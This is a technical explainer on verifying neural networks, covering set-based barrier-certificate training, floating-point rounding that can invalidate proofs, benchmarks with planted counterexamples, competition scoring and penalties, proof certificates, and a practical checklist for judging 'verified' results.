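After set-based training of a classifier, someone still has to verify it, because the loss contains a measure of size instead of the property itself. Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove this step for barrier certificates, the networks whose output separates a physical system's reachable states from its unsafe ones. Their loss has three parts, one for each condition that a barrier B must meet:

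- for the unsafe states, max(0, μ − lowest B)
- for the starting states, max(0, highest B)
- for each piece of the zero set, max(0, μ + highest rate of change of B).

Zonotope enclosures give the lowest and highest values, and μ is a small positive margin. No part can be negative, so if the total is zero, all three conditions hold for every state in the sets. Training can then stop, and the network is already a proof of safety.

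The third part takes the most work. The zero set moves whenever the weights change, so the program must enclose it again at every step. As the system moves, B changes at the rate ∇B(x)·f(x), where f(x) is the system's velocity in state x. The program encloses the possible gradients by running backpropagation on sets, encloses f separately, and multiplies the two.

Older tools such as FOSSIL train a network on sampled states, check it with a solver, and train again if the solver finds a counterexample. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared the approaches on 13 systems, with ten random starts for each. Set-based training found a valid barrier every time, in 0.5 to 19 seconds on average. FOSSIL succeeded in 70% to 100% of runs, depending on the system. On an eight-dimensional system, FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds and set-based training took 1.0. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, including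 one with exponential and sine terms, where it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

These networks are easy to enclose. Eight of the 13 barriers consist of a single linear layer, so they have flat zero sets and no activation functions to approximate. Those eight include every system with more than three dimensions, so the results don't show how well the method handles curved barriers in higher dimensions. The perfect success rate also depended on choosing the network and the splitting settings separately for each system. On a four-dimensional system, the single linear layer succeeded in every run, while a network with two activation layers succeeded in only 30% to 50% of runs. A run that never reaches zero loss doesn't establish whether the system is safe.

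## Checking that a verdict can be trusted

Anyone can check a "falsified" verdict by running the network once on the counterexample, but a "verified" verdict normally includes nothing to check, so a user has to trust the verifier's mathematics, code and arithmetic. The verifier may round a bound the wrong way or contain a coding error, and the deployed network may compute different numbers from the one analysed. The property may also be stated wrongly, for instance because someone forgot the input scaling, and checking the verifier cannot reveal that mistake.

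### How rounding can break a proof

Suppose a network's last neuron adds the numbers 1, 5 × 10⁻⁸, −1 and −3 × 10⁻⁸, and the property requires a positive sum. The exact sum is 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the property holds.

Many networks run in single precision, a 32-bit format with no number between 1 and about 1.00000012. If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds 1.00000005 down to 1. Subtracting 1 leaves 0, and the final result is −3 × 10⁻⁸, which violates the property.

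A verifier can protect its own bounds with outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, the first sum then lies between 1 and 1.00000012, and the final result between −3 × 10⁻⁸ and 8.9 × 10⁻⁸. This range contains both the exact answer and the computed one. It also contains 0, so the verdict is "unknown". (Zonotope programs cover rounding with an extra generator instead.)

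Double precision, the 64-bit format, makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller than in single precision, but a verifier that uses it without outward rounding still can't guarantee that its verdicts are correct.

PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their zonotope tool, but in the 2026 competition report they limit the claim to CPUs. This may be because outward rounding requires control over each operation, which fast GPU routines often don't give. Their 2026 entry ran on a server with a GPU, so the claim doesn't cover any proof computed on that GPU.

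### When the deployed network computes something else

Outward rounding ensures that a verdict holds for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program may still behave differently. In the example, a verifier that adds 1 and −1 first gets bounds very close to 2 × 10⁻⁸ and returns "verified". A deployed program that adds from left to right still gets −3 × 10⁻⁸.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call the two guarantees theoretical and practical soundness, and prove that the first doesn't imply the second. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so the same input can produce different outputs. A practically sound verifier has to bound them all. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding does this if the orders that give the smallest and largest results are known, but normally they aren't. Running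 the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help either, because the deployed network still rounds.

The error can also be large. Szász and colleagues point out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave bounds that the deployed network violated. A network's supplier could use this to hide harmful behaviour from a verifier.

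Earlier attacks have exploited floating-point error. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), showed that an attacker who can choose a network's weights or architecture can make CROWN return wrong results. Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding inside a mixed-integer programming solver in 2021. In 2025, Shanmugavelu and colleagues produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations. These attacks were all deliberate, so they don't show how often numerical error accidentally invalidates a proof about an ordinary trained network.

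One safeguard is to require a larger margin. When a computer adds n numbers in single precision, the error in any order is at most about

(n − 1) × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × (the sum of their absolute values).

For the four numbers above, this gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is 18 times the margin. A verifier could widen every neuron's range by such an amount, but this would make the enclosures looser.

Another option is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which represents values as whole-number multiples of a small unit. Adding whole numbers gives the same answer in any order unless the total is too large to store. The verifier must still model rounding in the other steps, and verifying quantised networks can be harder in theory.

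### Tests with known answers

A coding error can make a verifier report a property as verified when it doesn't hold, even if the mathematics is right. Ordinary benchmarks often miss such errors because nobody knows whether the hard properties hold, so nobody can tell a false proof from a valid one unless a tool finds a counterexample.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) solves this by planting counterexamples. It trains each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs and to classify most others robustly, so that standard attacks don't find the planted ones. The benchmark's designers can keep these inputs secret from verifier developers. The original set has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

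SAT ReLU, another competition benchmark, uses the same link between logic puzzles and networks that is used to prove verification is NP-hard. Its designer generates 50 solvable 3-SAT puzzles and 50 unsolvable ones, then turns each into a network with one hidden layer. A counterexample exists if and only if the puzzle is solvable, and every input in the counterexample must be exactly 0 or 1.

SobolBox shows how such a test can improve a tool. It samples the network's outputs and returns "verified" if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. In 2025 it received 33 penalties on SAT ReLU. The 2026 version has a separate mode for zero-or-one inputs that never returns "verified", and it found 49 of the 50 counterexamples without a penalty.

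Passing these tests shows only that the tool made no detected mistake on these networks.

### When a counterexample counts

Counterexamples are easy to check, but rounding affects them too. In 2025 the competition's organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶.

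On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, for example, the choice moved NNV from first place under the strict scoring to last place with the tolerance. NNV claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved only 100 and found 29 counterexamples. Since 190 and 29 add up to 219, at least 19 properties had both a credited proof and a credited counterexample. With the tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties. One of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the extra claimed proofs.

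A tolerance has its own problem, because it changes the question. If the property requires an output above 0 and the true minimum is 10⁻⁷, a proof is correct, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ also accepts a counterexample. The 2026 rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, treat inputs and outputs differently:

- The input must satisfy the specification exactly.
- The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed software version on a CPU. If the output is exactly a violation, the counterexample earns full points and can overturn another tool's "verified".
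- If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot overturn a proof.

Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference run also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the limit may still be invalid in exact arithmetic.

A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one, so guessing "verified" raises its expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. But it normally loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof scores the same as a correct one.

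### Which tools failed

The table gives the number of penalties in the regular track. It doesn't separate false proofs from invalid or missing counterexamples.

| Tool | 2025, strict | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
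| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |

Three other newcomers in 2026, vibecheck, Bright and n2v, had no penalties.

In 2025, CORA claimed 18 proofs on SoundnessBench and NeuralSAT claimed 12, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to all 50 properties. If the counterexamples planted in the benchmark are genuine, all 30 claimed proofs were false. Both tools still received points for them under the strict scoring. Koller and colleagues' proof that refinement is sound doesn't rule out false proofs from CORA, because it covers the method and not the program. In 2026, CORA claimed 14 proofs on a new version of the benchmark, which includes properties that hold, and received no penalty there.

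α,β-CROWN's one penalty in 2026 was on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed. CORA's was on SAT ReLU. CORA proved all 50 properties that hold there and found 49 valid counterexamples, so on the last property it either claimed a false proof or gave an invalid counterexample.

The many penalties in 2026 probably came more from bad counterexamples than from false proofs. Agate's developer blames its penalties on a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on safeNLP, where it had none in 2025. The competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for both years, so the stricter check on inputs is a likely cause.

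A lack of penalties can also mislead readers about whether a verifier is sound. In 2026, ACT claimed proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most properties with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may be right about all 200, but the competition was unlikely to catch any false proofs.

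### Proofs that another program can check

A more general solution is for the verifier to write out its proof as a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. In the running example, splitting on h₂ proves that y₁ + y₂ stays below 2.05. The certificate would list the split and the formula for the sum in each case. The checker would then confirm that the two cases cover every input and that neither formula can exceed 2. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split.

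In larger proofs, each case would also list the multipliers that combine its inequalities into a contradiction. The checker would only have to repeat the arithmetic, which it can do exactly with fractions. The main difficulty is the size of the certificate. α,β-CROWN's proof for the simplified drone used 1.1 billion subproblems, and a certificate would need an entry for each one that the verifier didn't split further.

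Researchers are actively working on this. Ladner and colleagues cite 2022 work by Isac and colleagues, a 2025 paper on certificates for proofs that use simplified networks, and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by NeuralSAT's developers. The competition doesn't yet require certificates for "verified" verdicts, but its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

Machine-checked proofs have so far covered only parts of the verification process. Athavale and colleagues' Isabelle proof, for instance, covers how their method represents pairs of similar inputs, but not the whole verifier. Even a perfect certificate for the exact network does not establish what the deployed network computes.

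A check that takes less computation can expose some coding errors. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the values stay within the computed bounds. If a programmer forgot the error term for y₂ in the running example, the computed upper bound would be 0.75, and one sample with y₂ = 1 would reveal the mistake.

### A verifier written by an AI

vibecheck, which came second in 2026, makes these questions more pressing. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines zonotopes, star sets, linear bounds and an exact solver with a GPU-based splitting procedure that they describe as "maybe new".

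Its results are good evidence in its favour. The organisers' check covers its 1,161 counterexamples, so trust in them doesn't depend on who wrote the code. No other tool overturned any of its 1,947 proofs, and it never reported more proofs than α,β-CROWN on any benchmark. About half of its proofs are on ten benchmarks where both tools settled every property and neither received a penalty. It also answered all 100 SAT ReLU properties correctly. On SoundnessBench, it made no detected errors and left seven of the 60 properties undecided.

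This evidence is limited because many of the benchmarks come from earlier years. Developers can test and adjust their tools on them, so a bug that affects only other kinds of network could go unnoticed. Vibecheck also shares some techniques with α,β-CROWN, so the two could agree because they make the same mistake. The competition report cites only a blog post and the code for vibecheck, and its developers' description doesn't claim floating-point soundness.

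SoundnessBench found bugs in established verifiers, so a longer history and published papers don't guarantee correct code either. Anyone can inspect the public source code, but a certificate for each proof would matter more, because users could check the result without trusting the code or its author.

### What to check when handed a "verified" result

- Read the property file. Check the units, the input scaling, and whether "and" or "or" joins the inequalities, then run the centre of the input set through the network.
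- Find out whether "verified" means a proof or only a high probability.
- Confirm that the verified file is the network in use, and that nobody has retrained, quantised or merged it since.
- Ask which number format the verifier used, whether it rounded outwards, and whether its guarantee covers the hardware it ran on.
- Compare the proved margin with the rounding error of the deployed program. Be especially careful if the network came from someone you don't trust.
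- Attack the deployed program itself on the same input set, and check that sampled neuron values stay within the verifier's bounds.
- Look up how the same version of the tool did on SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU.
- Ask for a certificate. If there isn't one, run a second verifier that shares as little code and method with the first as possible.
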